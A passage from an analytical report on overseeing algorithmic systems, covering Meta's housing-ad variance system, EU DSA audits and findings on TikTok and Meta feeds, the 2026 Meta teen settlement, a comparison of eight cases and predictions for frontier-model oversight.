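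There is no evidence that Meta exploited this gap, and the Justice Department said in 2023 that the system would run on all housing ads. In the published results, larger ads did slightly better on average. In mid-2024, 85.5% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions were within the 10% limit on race, compared with 83.8% of all ads with at least 300. But these averages could easily hide failures among the few ads that reach millions of people. The researchers recommend separate targets for ads of different sizes.

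Their third criticism is that Meta can level down, or close a gap by showing the ad less to the group that sees it more. In four of the six pairs for the hair product ad, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In a fifth, one group's numbers fell substantially without a matching rise in the other's.

The group losing out here was often the one the law was meant to protect, because the ad had originally reached more Black users and more women. The formula treats an excess the same way as a shortfall, so if mostly Black users were interested in a flat, the system would push the ad away from them.

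### A cheaper alternative

The researchers also compared one $20 campaign with the system on to four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, the four smaller campaigns reached more people in every group, so they also cost less per person. Fairer delivery therefore does not require the extra cost of Meta's system.

The researchers present this only as a demonstration, because equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions. It would also be hard to use for real housing ads, because advertisers cannot target them by sex and rarely know the race of the people in their audience. The researchers suggest that Meta could split budgets on advertisers' behalf using the race estimates it already makes. But Meta uses those estimates only to measure groups in total, and splitting budgets would mean assigning individual users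 to campaigns by estimated race. That raises legal and privacy questions that the researchers did not have to answer for their experiment.

Some of the defects have simpler remedies, such as counting people instead of impressions and preventing the system from reducing an ad's total audience. Ebadolahi (2025) turns these and other points into minimum standards for future settlements in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*. Ebadolahi also objects that the system covers only sex and race and does not address discrimination against combinations of groups. The department's complaint also covered religion, disability, family status and national origin.

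### The case for the settlement

The department concluded before the launch that the system would substantially reduce variance. It also stressed that a court would oversee Meta's ad targeting and delivery for the first time. Writing for Meta in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023) argued that the company could not wait for a consensus on what fair advertising meant before acting. Mashayekhi and colleagues (2023), the Meta researchers who described the system, noted that even experts had struggled to say what fairness should mean in particular contexts.

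This is a reasonable defence. The 2019 settlement left the delivery algorithm unchanged, while the 2022 settlement changed it, and the outside test confirmed that racial variance fell. Publishing numerical targets allowed detailed criticism of them, and agreeing on them at the start avoided an impasse like the one at Upstart. But the variance measure that Meta and the department chose was easier to check than the benefit it stood for, and a lower variance does not help a woman looking for a flat if she still does not see the ad.

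### After June 2026

The settlement expired under its terms on 27 June 2026, four years after the court approved it. Neither side appears to have announced an extension, an early end or the expiry itself.

The public record stops much earlier. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, lists five Guidehouse reports, the last updated in December 2024. A schedule of one every four months would have produced about ten reports. The department last updated a second page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement*, on 24 January 2025. Guidehouse may have continued its reviews without the department publishing them.

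The limits on targeting are still in place. Under Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, housing advertisers must include all genders and generally all adult ages, and cannot target an area with a radius of less than 15 miles or use lookalike audiences. Meta's help page on these ads was still online that September, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms.

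Neither page shows whether the Variance Reduction System is still running. Meta's original announcement has no notice of withdrawal, but the company last updated it in December 2023. Meta now has less reason to keep the system if it makes ads more expensive, although the Fair Housing Act still applies. The department's promise not to sue over the same allegations also ended with the settlement, which permanently released only the claims the department had in 2022.

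Advertisers might not notice if Meta switched the system off, because they never saw the multiplier. But an outsider could find out by repeating the paired test. With the system off, labeling the hair product ad as a housing ad should no longer change who sees it. The ad budget for the original 36 pairs was only $1,440.

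## Social media feeds: yearly audits in the EU and court-backed changes in the US

Meta's 2022 settlement covered only its housing ads. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to the recommender systems that fill the rest of the feed, on Meta's platforms and its rivals'. The DSA took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, when their feeds already had hundreds of millions of users. TikTok alone has 170 million in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). American attorneys general instead sued Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to redesign parts of Facebook and Instagram for teenagers.

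### What the DSA requires

The strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU:

- Every year, the platform must assess how its service, including the design of its recommender system, could harm such things as public health, elections or children. It must then take effective measures against the risks it finds.
- It must explain the main factors behind its recommendations and offer a version of the feed that does not rely on profiling, meaning what the platform has inferred about the user. A chronological feed is the simplest example.
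- It must hire and pay an independent auditor once a year. If the result is not positive, it must act on the auditor's recommendations or explain why it has not.
- It must give researchers access to data, including some internal data if regulators have vetted the researchers.

Lawmakers provided for data access because they knew too little about how the largest platforms worked, according to *The legal significance of independent research based on Article 40 DSA*. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that the detailed rules for vetted researchers came only in 2025.

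The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. But the law sets no benchmark for how much risk is acceptable, so platforms have a lot of freedom to set their own. They can also keep the profiled feed as the default, in which case the alternative helps only people who find it and switch to it.

### One audit from contract to reply

A DSA audit works much like a financial one. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) explains that first-round auditors followed a general assurance standard whose techniques come from financial auditing. Auditors inspect documents and samples of code, interview managers, watch staff follow procedures and repeat some checks themselves. For each duty, they give a positive, positive-with-comments or negative conclusion, or a disclaimer if they decline to judge.

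Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, follows X through two rounds:

1. X hired FTI Consulting for its first audit. The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, partly over how it managed risks.
2. FTI reached negative conclusions on how X assessed and reduced risks. It found basic gaps in X's analysis of its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have assessed the data risks separately but did not produce the document.
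3. In its formal reply, X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued that the law was still unclear and that the Commission might end up disagreeing with FTI.
4. X hired a different firm, BDO, for the second audit, which covered August 2024 to June 2025 according to the report published by X (2025). BDO gave no conclusion on the duties that the Commission was investigating.

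FTI had also objected to X's policy of leaving borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X counted this only as a safeguard, but FTI thought X should also have assessed the risk of leaving the posts up.

X was right that the Commission might read the law differently from FTI, though Albert considers this a weak excuse for disregarding the findings altogether. Changing auditors is not suspicious in itself, since some other EU audit rules require it. But X could predict what BDO would do, because BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that advises auditors in many cases not to judge duties the Commission is already investigating. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert thinks auditors also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

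Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress had received disclaimers on their risk duties in the first round for the same reason. A duty can therefore go without an independent check just when the regulator suspects a breach, and the gap could last for years if the case goes to appeal. Daniel Holznagel, a legal scholar, doubts that the DSA allows such disclaimers, but by December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed the question. Platforms can also switch auditors, which Sweden's benefits agency could not do with its inspectorate, although it could reject the inspectorate's finding.

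Even FTI's audit dealt mostly with procedure. It found that X had not properly analysed its recommender system, but did not measure the system's effects on users.

### What the auditors concluded about feeds

Solarova and colleagues compared the first-round audits of four platforms, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. One of the duties they examined requires platforms to let users change how their feed works.

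| Platform | Auditor | What the auditor reported | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Changing the options changed the recommendations | Positive |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | The options existed and were easy to reach | Positive |
| TikTok | KPMG | Too little evidence that the options worked throughout the period | Negative |

TikTok got the worst result, but its auditor had applied the most demanding test. EY's check on YouTube could detect a change in the recommendations, but the report did not give its size, so an option that altered 5% of recommendations could have passed as easily as one that altered 95%. On Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed only that users could reach the controls, in two nearly identical reports. Solarova and colleagues noticed that auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence reached negative conclusions, while unsupported claims passed.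 If this pattern continues, platforms will have a reason to prefer auditors who test less.

The audits of advertising to children had similar weaknesses. The DSA bans ads based on profiling if the platform is reasonably certain that a user is under 18. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated its sorting of adults and minors "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures. Meta's auditors accepted the age users had entered, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 19 would count as an adult.

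Auditors also rely on information supplied by the platforms, which may be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite an earlier test of TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. When accounts had never commented on anything, TikTok still explained 34% of the videos they saw by saying they had "commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked only that TikTok provided explanations would have missed this error.

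The study used only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. But other researchers had similar concerns. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors for being reluctant to interpret the law or assess serious risks, especially those from recommender systems. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that without clear standards, the value of an audit depends on which firm does it and how that firm defines the key terms.

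According to Compact, every first-round audit report except Wikipedia's included at least one negative conclusion. Results improved in the second round, published in November and December 2025. KPMG (2026), itself a DSA auditor, calculated that positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%.

The rest were positive with comments, and the three categories add up to 100% in both years, so the percentages appear to leave out disclaimers. Leaving them out can make an average look better than it should. Suppose auditors reach 100 conclusions in the first year, 72 of them positive and 11 negative. The next year they decline to judge five of the duties that failed, and nothing else changes. The negative share falls to 6 out of 95, or about 6%, and the positive share rises to 76%, although no platform has improved. X's risk duties went from negative to no conclusion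 when it changed auditors. Some of the improvement may be real, but it is impossible to tell how much from the percentages alone.

### What the Commission found on the same platforms

The Commission has been much more direct about TikTok's feed, preliminarily finding on 6 November 2026 that it breached the DSA by drawing users into "rabbit holes". The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about, for example, sadness, isolation or body image.

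Its investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as diet videos that might be harmless on their own. They obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Officials described this work in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), and one said the investigators had not needed the exact algorithm.

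TikTok's safeguards include "dispersion", which is supposed to break up runs of similar videos. The Commission found that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. It wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want instead of on signals such as how long they watch.

TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The Commission keeps its specific testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, which is sensible but prevents outside researchers from repeating the tests.

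TikTok had identified the same risk. Its 2025 risk assessment, examined in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), accepted that repeated exposure to permitted videos could harm wellbeing. TikTok combined this risk with others, such as dangerous challenges and overuse, and rated the whole category "medium-high" before safeguards and "medium" after them. To support the lower rating, it pointed to its removal of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those removals cannot show whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that TikTok allows. TikTok also did not disclose how many similar videos in a row it would tolerate.

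The audits gave little warning of the Commission's conclusions:

| Platform | First audit of its risk duties | Commission's position on the feed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Disclaimer | Preliminary breaches in February and November 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram | Disclaimer | Preliminary breach in July 2026 |
| X | Negative | Still investigating its risk duties in December 2025 |

The February finding was about TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported that the July finding against Meta covered similar features.

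None of these findings had led to a fine by early December 2026. The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million for X in December 2025, was for breaches of transparency duties, including misleading blue checkmarks and an advertising archive that researchers could not use reliably (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Two larger fines went to online marketplaces, €550 million for AliExpress over unsafe and counterfeit goods (ABC News, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with record 550M-euro fine over unsafe and counterfeit goods*) and €200 million for Temu. The Commission later accepted Temu's plan to fix the problems (Euronews, 2026, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*). Feeds are probably harder cases, because a regulator can buy a dangerous toy and test it, but the harm from a feed builds up over many videos that are individually legal.

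A platform can also report the same risk every year without reducing it. On 3 December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk from these ads had stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual assessments.

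In September 2026 the Commission introduced a bill, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to choose what children see. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule.

### Can outsiders measure a feed's effects?

Outsiders can measure what a feed shows people more easily than how it affects them. Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors use simulated users. An auditor could create two identical accounts, have one linger on sad videos, and compare what TikTok recommends to each. The same method could test whether pressing "not interested" still changes recommendations a week later. But simulated users have no moods or opinions, so this method can't measure a feed's effects on either.

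Data from real users alone don't solve this problem. If people who watch many sad videos are unhappier than others, the videos may have made them unhappy, or they may have already been unhappy and sought the videos out. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the feed for a randomly chosen group and comparing that group with everyone else.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, academics worked with Meta around the 2020 US election to give a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, while a control group kept the usual ranked one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil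 posts on Facebook. The chronological feed did not significantly change their political attitudes, knowledge or polarisation.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi et al., 2024) later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The share of misinformation in what users saw then fell by about a quarter. The experiment had therefore compared a chronological feed with a temporary, unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking. Its measurements were valid for that version, but readers could wrongly conclude that the ordinary version also protected people from misinformation. Guess and colleagues had warned that a different ranking system might have produced different results, and Meta had announced some of the emergency measures at the time.

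More recent experiments on X did not need the platform's cooperation, because X lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on some questions, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

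The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after ranking was turned off. This may help explain why the 2020 experiment, which only turned ranking off for people who were used to it, found no change in attitudes. It is also a problem for the DSA's alternative feed, because a user who turns off profiling after several years keeps the list of followed accounts that the profiled feed helped build.

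In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change the X feeds of about 1,250 volunteers. The extension used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved them up or down the feed for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder. The effect is small, but the experiment shows that outsiders can test a specific change to a feed, at least for people who use it in a browser.

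These experiments measured adults' political views, whereas the Commission's case against TikTok is about mental health, especially that of young and vulnerable people. The companies may hold the most useful evidence on this. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had kept about 10% of its users as a control group, without design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can tell from his death whether the changes would have helped him, but comparing the whole control group with other users could show whether they reduced repeated exposure, and perhaps whether they affected wellbeing.

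Vetted researchers might be able to request results like these under the DSA, but researchers have had difficulty getting even public data. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to such data, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*.

### Meta's settlement with the states

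In the US, attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to drive compulsive use by children and misled the public about the risks. The trial began in federal court in California on 18 August 2026, and eight days later the two sides announced a proposed settlement, which still needed court approval. Press counts of the jurisdictions differ, but *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists 51: 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

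Some terms depend on whether other social media companies accept similar ones. The payment figures in this table come from the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026), and Meta would make the payments over ten years.

| Term | Initially | If other platforms agree to similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for under-18s | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night-time block for under-18s | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
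| Payment | At least $12.1 billion | $5 billion more |

The stricter limits would hurt Meta less if its rivals adopted them too, because teenagers who reached their time limit would have fewer platforms to switch to. Meta has urged its rivals to adopt similar measures, according to Newsday.

Meta would also silence notifications to teenagers overnight and during school hours by default, hide the number of likes, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It would have to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours and offer teenagers a feed that is not personalised.

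The time limits in Meta's settlement are stronger than the tools that the Commission criticised at TikTok, because they apply unless a parent lifts them. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*, the Commission found that users could easily dismiss TikTok's time reminders, and that its parental controls required extra time and skill from parents. The settlement's change to the feed is weaker, because a teenager has to choose the non-personalised version, whereas the Commission is asking TikTok to change how it personalises recommendations.

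An independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources" would check Meta's compliance, report regularly and be free to take concerns directly to the attorneys general. This is a broader role than Guidehouse had in reviewing Meta's housing ads. The auditor should be able to verify the time limits and the six-hour response rate fairly easily. But a fast response to a report can still be wrong, and the attorney general's summary mentions no target for teenagers' sleep or mental health. The auditor could therefore confirm that Meta had complied with every term without learning whether teenagers were better off.

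The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the deal. In *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, Greene (2026) objects that Meta would have to estimate the age of all its users, including adults, which he considers a threat to their rights. Teenagers could avoid the restrictions only through their parents, who would in return receive a lot of information about their children's online lives. Greene also warns that the attorneys general seem to gain the power to enforce Meta's rules on "age inappropriate content", which Meta itself has struggled to apply.

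The objection about age is hard to avoid, because Meta cannot apply stricter limits to teenagers without some way of telling which users are teenagers. Relying on the age that users enter, as Meta's DSA auditors did, protects privacy better but lets any teenager avoid the limits by lying about their age. The parental controls involve a similar trade-off, since a teenager who uses Instagram to find support that is missing at home may have good reason to keep it private.

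*Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls for more action on the data practices that EPIC blames for the harm. Thousands of similar lawsuits by individuals and school districts can continue despite the settlement.

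## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases. The years given are the time between the first outside report of a fault and the first change to the affected part of the system.

| Case | Who raised the alarm | Access for outsiders | Standard | Years to change | Change | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit reports | Congress, then borrowers | Borrowers' own files | Accurate entries, specific reasons | No single start | Rights to see, dispute and get reasons | Wrong entries, but not refused loans |
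| Upstart | An advocacy group | Loan data, list of inputs | Approval ratio of 0.90; accuracy disputed | Under 1 | New college groupings, better tests | None reported |
| Michigan | Claimants and their lawyers | Court evidence, state audits | Proof of intent | Under 1 | No more automatic fraud findings | About 44,000 reversals, refunds, damages |
| Robodebt | Government lawyers, then a tribunal member | Documents, some withheld | Good administration, later legality | Nearly 3 | End of averaging | Refunds and two settlements |
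| Sweden | An inspectorate | Outcomes for 6,129 people, no model | Equal treatment | 7 | Withdrawal | None reported |
| Rotterdam and Amsterdam | City auditors; Amsterdam's own staff | Rotterdam's model and data; Amsterdam's totals | Bias and traceability; equal wrong flags | Under 1 | Withdrawal of both models | None reported |
| Meta's housing ads | Researchers, housing department | Totals from Meta | Limits on variance | About 4 | Adjusted ad auctions | None reported |
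| Social media feeds | Whistleblower, regulators, attorneys general | Internal documents, for regulators | Lower risk, with no benchmark | 3, still pending | Optional unprofiled feed; teenage limits proposed | Payments proposed |

Pressure on operators explains more about how quickly they acted than the strength of the evidence does. Upstart changed its model within a year of an advocacy group's test with 26 price quotes, while Sweden's inspectorate had a random sample of real outcomes and waited seven years. Upstart faced senators and civil rights lawyers, and Michigan faced a federal lawsuit, but the Swedish inspectorate had no power over the benefits agency. Rotterdam moved quickly without any such threat, perhaps because it could go back to random checks.

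### Who finds the fault

Insiders often knew about the faults first, although the table may suggest that outsiders find them. Lawyers inside the Australian government doubted income averaging before Robodebt began. Facebook's data scientists had linked the angry emoji to misinformation before a whistleblower told the public. In Amsterdam, the city's own staff measured the bias.

A South African case also fits this pattern. About 8 million people there receive a monthly grant of R370 (about $23), and the agency that pays it automatically checks applicants against government databases and their bank accounts. Applicants fail the bank check if they received more than R624 that month, even if the money was a loan or belonged to someone else (Wits University, *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant*, 2026). In January 2025, High Court judge Twala ruled that both checks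 were unreasonable in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). Twala noted that the agency had already called the bank check a "blunt instrument" in its own reports.

Outsiders more reliably force a response. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns to get rid of harmful algorithms. Oregon had spent four years running a tool that predicted child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a critical story, and the state decided to drop it two weeks later. Across the 40 cases, owners responded sooner when criticism had spread widely. In Amsterdam, by contrast, officials ended the pilot because of their own results.

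### Access, and systems that change

Operators usually decide what outsiders may see. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The auditor only had to compare results between groups, using either totals or individual records. Trimming or anonymising the individual records, as organisations often do for privacy, could sharply increase the auditor's error rates. An organisation can therefore appear cooperative by sharing data and still leave an auditor unable to measure a disparity.

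The exceptions mostly involve public bodies with legal powers. The European Commission obtained internal documents from TikTok, and Sweden's inspectorate released data that the benefits agency had refused to give reporters. People affected by a system can also pool what they know. According to Johnson and colleagues, legal aid groups and researchers in Missouri had home-care nurses fill out assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect the patients' care.

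Sometimes the deployer doesn't know how the system works either. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited a public employment agency in Barcelona that searched for candidates on a vendor's platform. The agency provided about 497,000 records, but the vendor had not told it how the platform matched and ranked people. The agency also had no record of the candidates each search left out, so neither it nor the auditor could check whether the platform was overlooking some groups.

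Findings can also go out of date quickly. In the Barcelona records, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished analysing it. But Robodebt used the same averaging rule for more than four years, so the tribunal's objection in 2017 was just as relevant in 2019. Findings go out of date mainly when a company keeps retraining its model or the people using it change, so auditors have much more time when the rule is fixed.

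### Passing the test

Meta met its targets for housing ads, but the ads reached fewer people for the same money. New York City's hiring law is a wider test of whether passing an audit means much. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, found that only 5% of covered employers had posted an audit and that 96% of the published audits reported passing ratios, as Galdón-Clavell recounts.

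The 5% does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether it covers their software. That discretion also makes the 96% hard to interpret, because an employer whose tool would fail an audit has a good reason to decide that it doesn't need one.

The city did little to find out. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to a technology vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The article also says the city had received only two complaints in two years. That is weak evidence that employers comply, because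 applicants often don't know that software has screened them, according to the comptroller's statement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has since promised improvements.

A vague standard can cause the same trouble even when everyone follows it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines five audits of software that helps US crime laboratories link DNA to suspects. Under the standard for these audits, laboratories are meant to restrict their use of the software according to the failures they find. All five audits could count as compliant, but none set any such restriction. At least one court has nevertheless counted compliance in favour of admitting the software's results.

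Totals can hide a problem too. In Barcelona, men and women did equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women made the shortlist only 0.79 times as often as men. South Africa's figures are more striking. The government tightened its grant rules in April 2022, and applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million while approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate was therefore about 69% both before and after. An auditor who tracked only that rate would have seen no change, although 5.3 million fewer people were getting the grant. (The automatic checks were not the only cause, since the government had also lowered the income limit.)

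Operators don't always pass. Amsterdam's model failed the city's own test, and X and TikTok both received negative conclusions from auditors they had hired. The pattern is a tendency, probably strongest when an operator can choose its test or decide that it doesn't need one.

### Switching off and paying back

In the four public-sector cases in the table, the government withdrew the system or its most harmful function. In the other four, companies kept their systems and changed them or accepted new duties. The cases therefore do not show that withdrawal is more common than repair. Johnson and colleagues count 24 of 40 systems as abandoned, but they had looked for campaigns that called for abandonment, and they counted a product as abandoned even if only one customer had dropped it. Palo Alto, for example, stopped using the crime prediction software PredPol while dozens of other US cities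 still had contracts with its maker.

A better explanation is how much else depends on the system. Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than software built into a bureaucracy. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. One of them asked the state to switch it off and bring back human assessments. Nobody at the state could explain why her hours had fallen. Ending the algorithm's use took three years and a court ruling, and officials then scrambled to find another way to allocate care.

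The Netherlands Court of Audit also warns that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Upstart and Facebook were never likely to withdraw their algorithms, which are most of their business. Michigan, however, gave up the automatic fraud findings it had come to rely on, though it kept the rest of the software.

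Sweden is the only case in which withdrawing a system clearly ended an inquiry. In Australia, the Royal Commission did its work years after the government had stopped averaging incomes. The chance that withdrawal will end an inquiry is a risk for regulators to plan for, but one case is too few to call it a pattern.

The evidence on past decisions is more consistent. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where an owner abandoned an algorithm already in use, the owner did not reconsider earlier decisions. Most owners paid no compensation either. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people who had sued, but nothing to hundreds of others whom the algorithm had affected similarly. Appeals don't necessarily lead to wrong decisions being corrected. South Africa's appeal process did not let applicants submit new evidence, so they could not use an appeal to correct a mistake in a government database.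 *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the groups challenging the system told the appeal court that the agency rejected 99% of appeals.

There are exceptions. After protests, British exam boards replaced every A-level grade that an algorithm had assigned with teachers' assessments. The boards already had a replacement for every grade, which is unusual. In Idaho, a settlement guaranteed people their original home-care budgets, but their lawyers had worked 2,000 hours on the case and spent more than $40,000 on experts. Across the eight cases, remedies went almost entirely to people who could identify a wrong entry or a sum of money. People whom a model had investigated needlessly, or who never saw a housing ad, got nothing.

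### When the backing ends

The CFPB removed disparate impact from its lending rules in 2026, and the Justice Department's published reports on Meta's housing ads stop long before the settlement expired. Upstart may be a counterexample, because it says it still tests its model and searches for fairer ones, but no monitor now publishes a check on that claim. Australia, by contrast, gave its Ombudsman stronger powers after Robodebt.

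Most of the evidence for this pattern comes from the United States in 2025 and 2026, so it may reflect one administration's policies more than a general rule. Legal backing is also not enough alone. New York's law was fully in force during the two years when the city barely enforced it. In South Africa, the government appealed the High Court ruling, and the appeal court heard the case in August 2026 but had still not ruled by 25 November, 22 months after the original judgment (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

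### What cases that went wrong can show

Most of the eight cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how common faults are or what share of them outsiders find. Suppose 100 systems have a serious fault. Staff quietly fix 60 of them, outsiders expose 10, and nobody notices the other 30. Anyone who studies the public record will find only the 10 that outsiders exposed, and may conclude that insiders never fix faults.

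These cases are better evidence of what happens after a fault becomes public. Even for that purpose, cases with a lawsuit, a public inquiry or persistent reporters are overrepresented, because those leave documents behind. Johnson and colleagues chose their cases partly by how much public information they could find, and searched mainly in English. Oversight that achieved nothing may have left fewer records, so the published cases could make oversight look more effective than it is.

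The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) is a useful check because it examined algorithms in current use that were selected mainly for their impact on the public and their risk, rather than because of a scandal. Only three of the nine met all the basic requirements. Six organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check their crime forecasting system for bias. Two organisations had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what.

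The minister responsible for digital government promised to act on the findings, but the auditors called the reactions of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. Because the auditors favoured risky systems when choosing what to audit, six failures out of nine probably overstates the problem across government. The weak controls they found also do not prove that people were harmed. Still, the result suggests that poor oversight is common well beyond the famous failures.

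### Predictions for frontier models

A frontier model combines features that were mostly separate in these cases. A company retrains it often, other organisations deploy it, and they may come to depend on it. If the surviving patterns carry over, the following should happen:

1. **Insiders will know first.** When a serious fault in a deployed model becomes public, it will usually turn out that staff at the developer or deployer already knew, and that they acted only after publicity or legal pressure. Evidence against this would be developers regularly disclosing and fixing serious faults before anyone outside complains.
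2. **Developers will decide what outsiders see, except where a law compels access.** Many deployers will also be unable to check the model they use. This is wrong if independent auditors routinely get the records they ask for without a legal power to demand them.
3. **Models will change before findings about them can be applied.** This is wrong if most audits finish while the tested version is still in use, or if their results reliably hold for the next version.
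4. **Developers will usually pass the tests they agree to, whether or not people benefit.** Frequent failures that delay or stop a product would count against this, as would independent evidence that better scores lead to better outcomes for the people affected.
5. **The more an organisation depends on a model, the less likely it is to switch it off.** Stand-alone products will disappear quickly after a scandal, while models built into daily work will get patches and new rules. Several large deployers shutting down such a model within weeks, with no replacement ready, would be evidence against this.
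6. **Most past decisions will stand.** Deployers will fix the model without reopening the cases it influenced, except where people can prove a financial loss. This is wrong if deployers commonly carry out full look-back reviews without a court or regulator ordering them.
7. **Outside checks will shrink when the law, settlement or political support behind them ends.** This is the least certain of the seven. It is wrong if developers keep paying for independent checks, and publishing the results, after they are free to stop.

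## Frontier models already built into government and business systems

The seven predictions concern developers and deployers, but other companies often stand between the two. The way a frontier model reaches an organisation affects who can see how it is used, change it or switch it off.

### Four ways in

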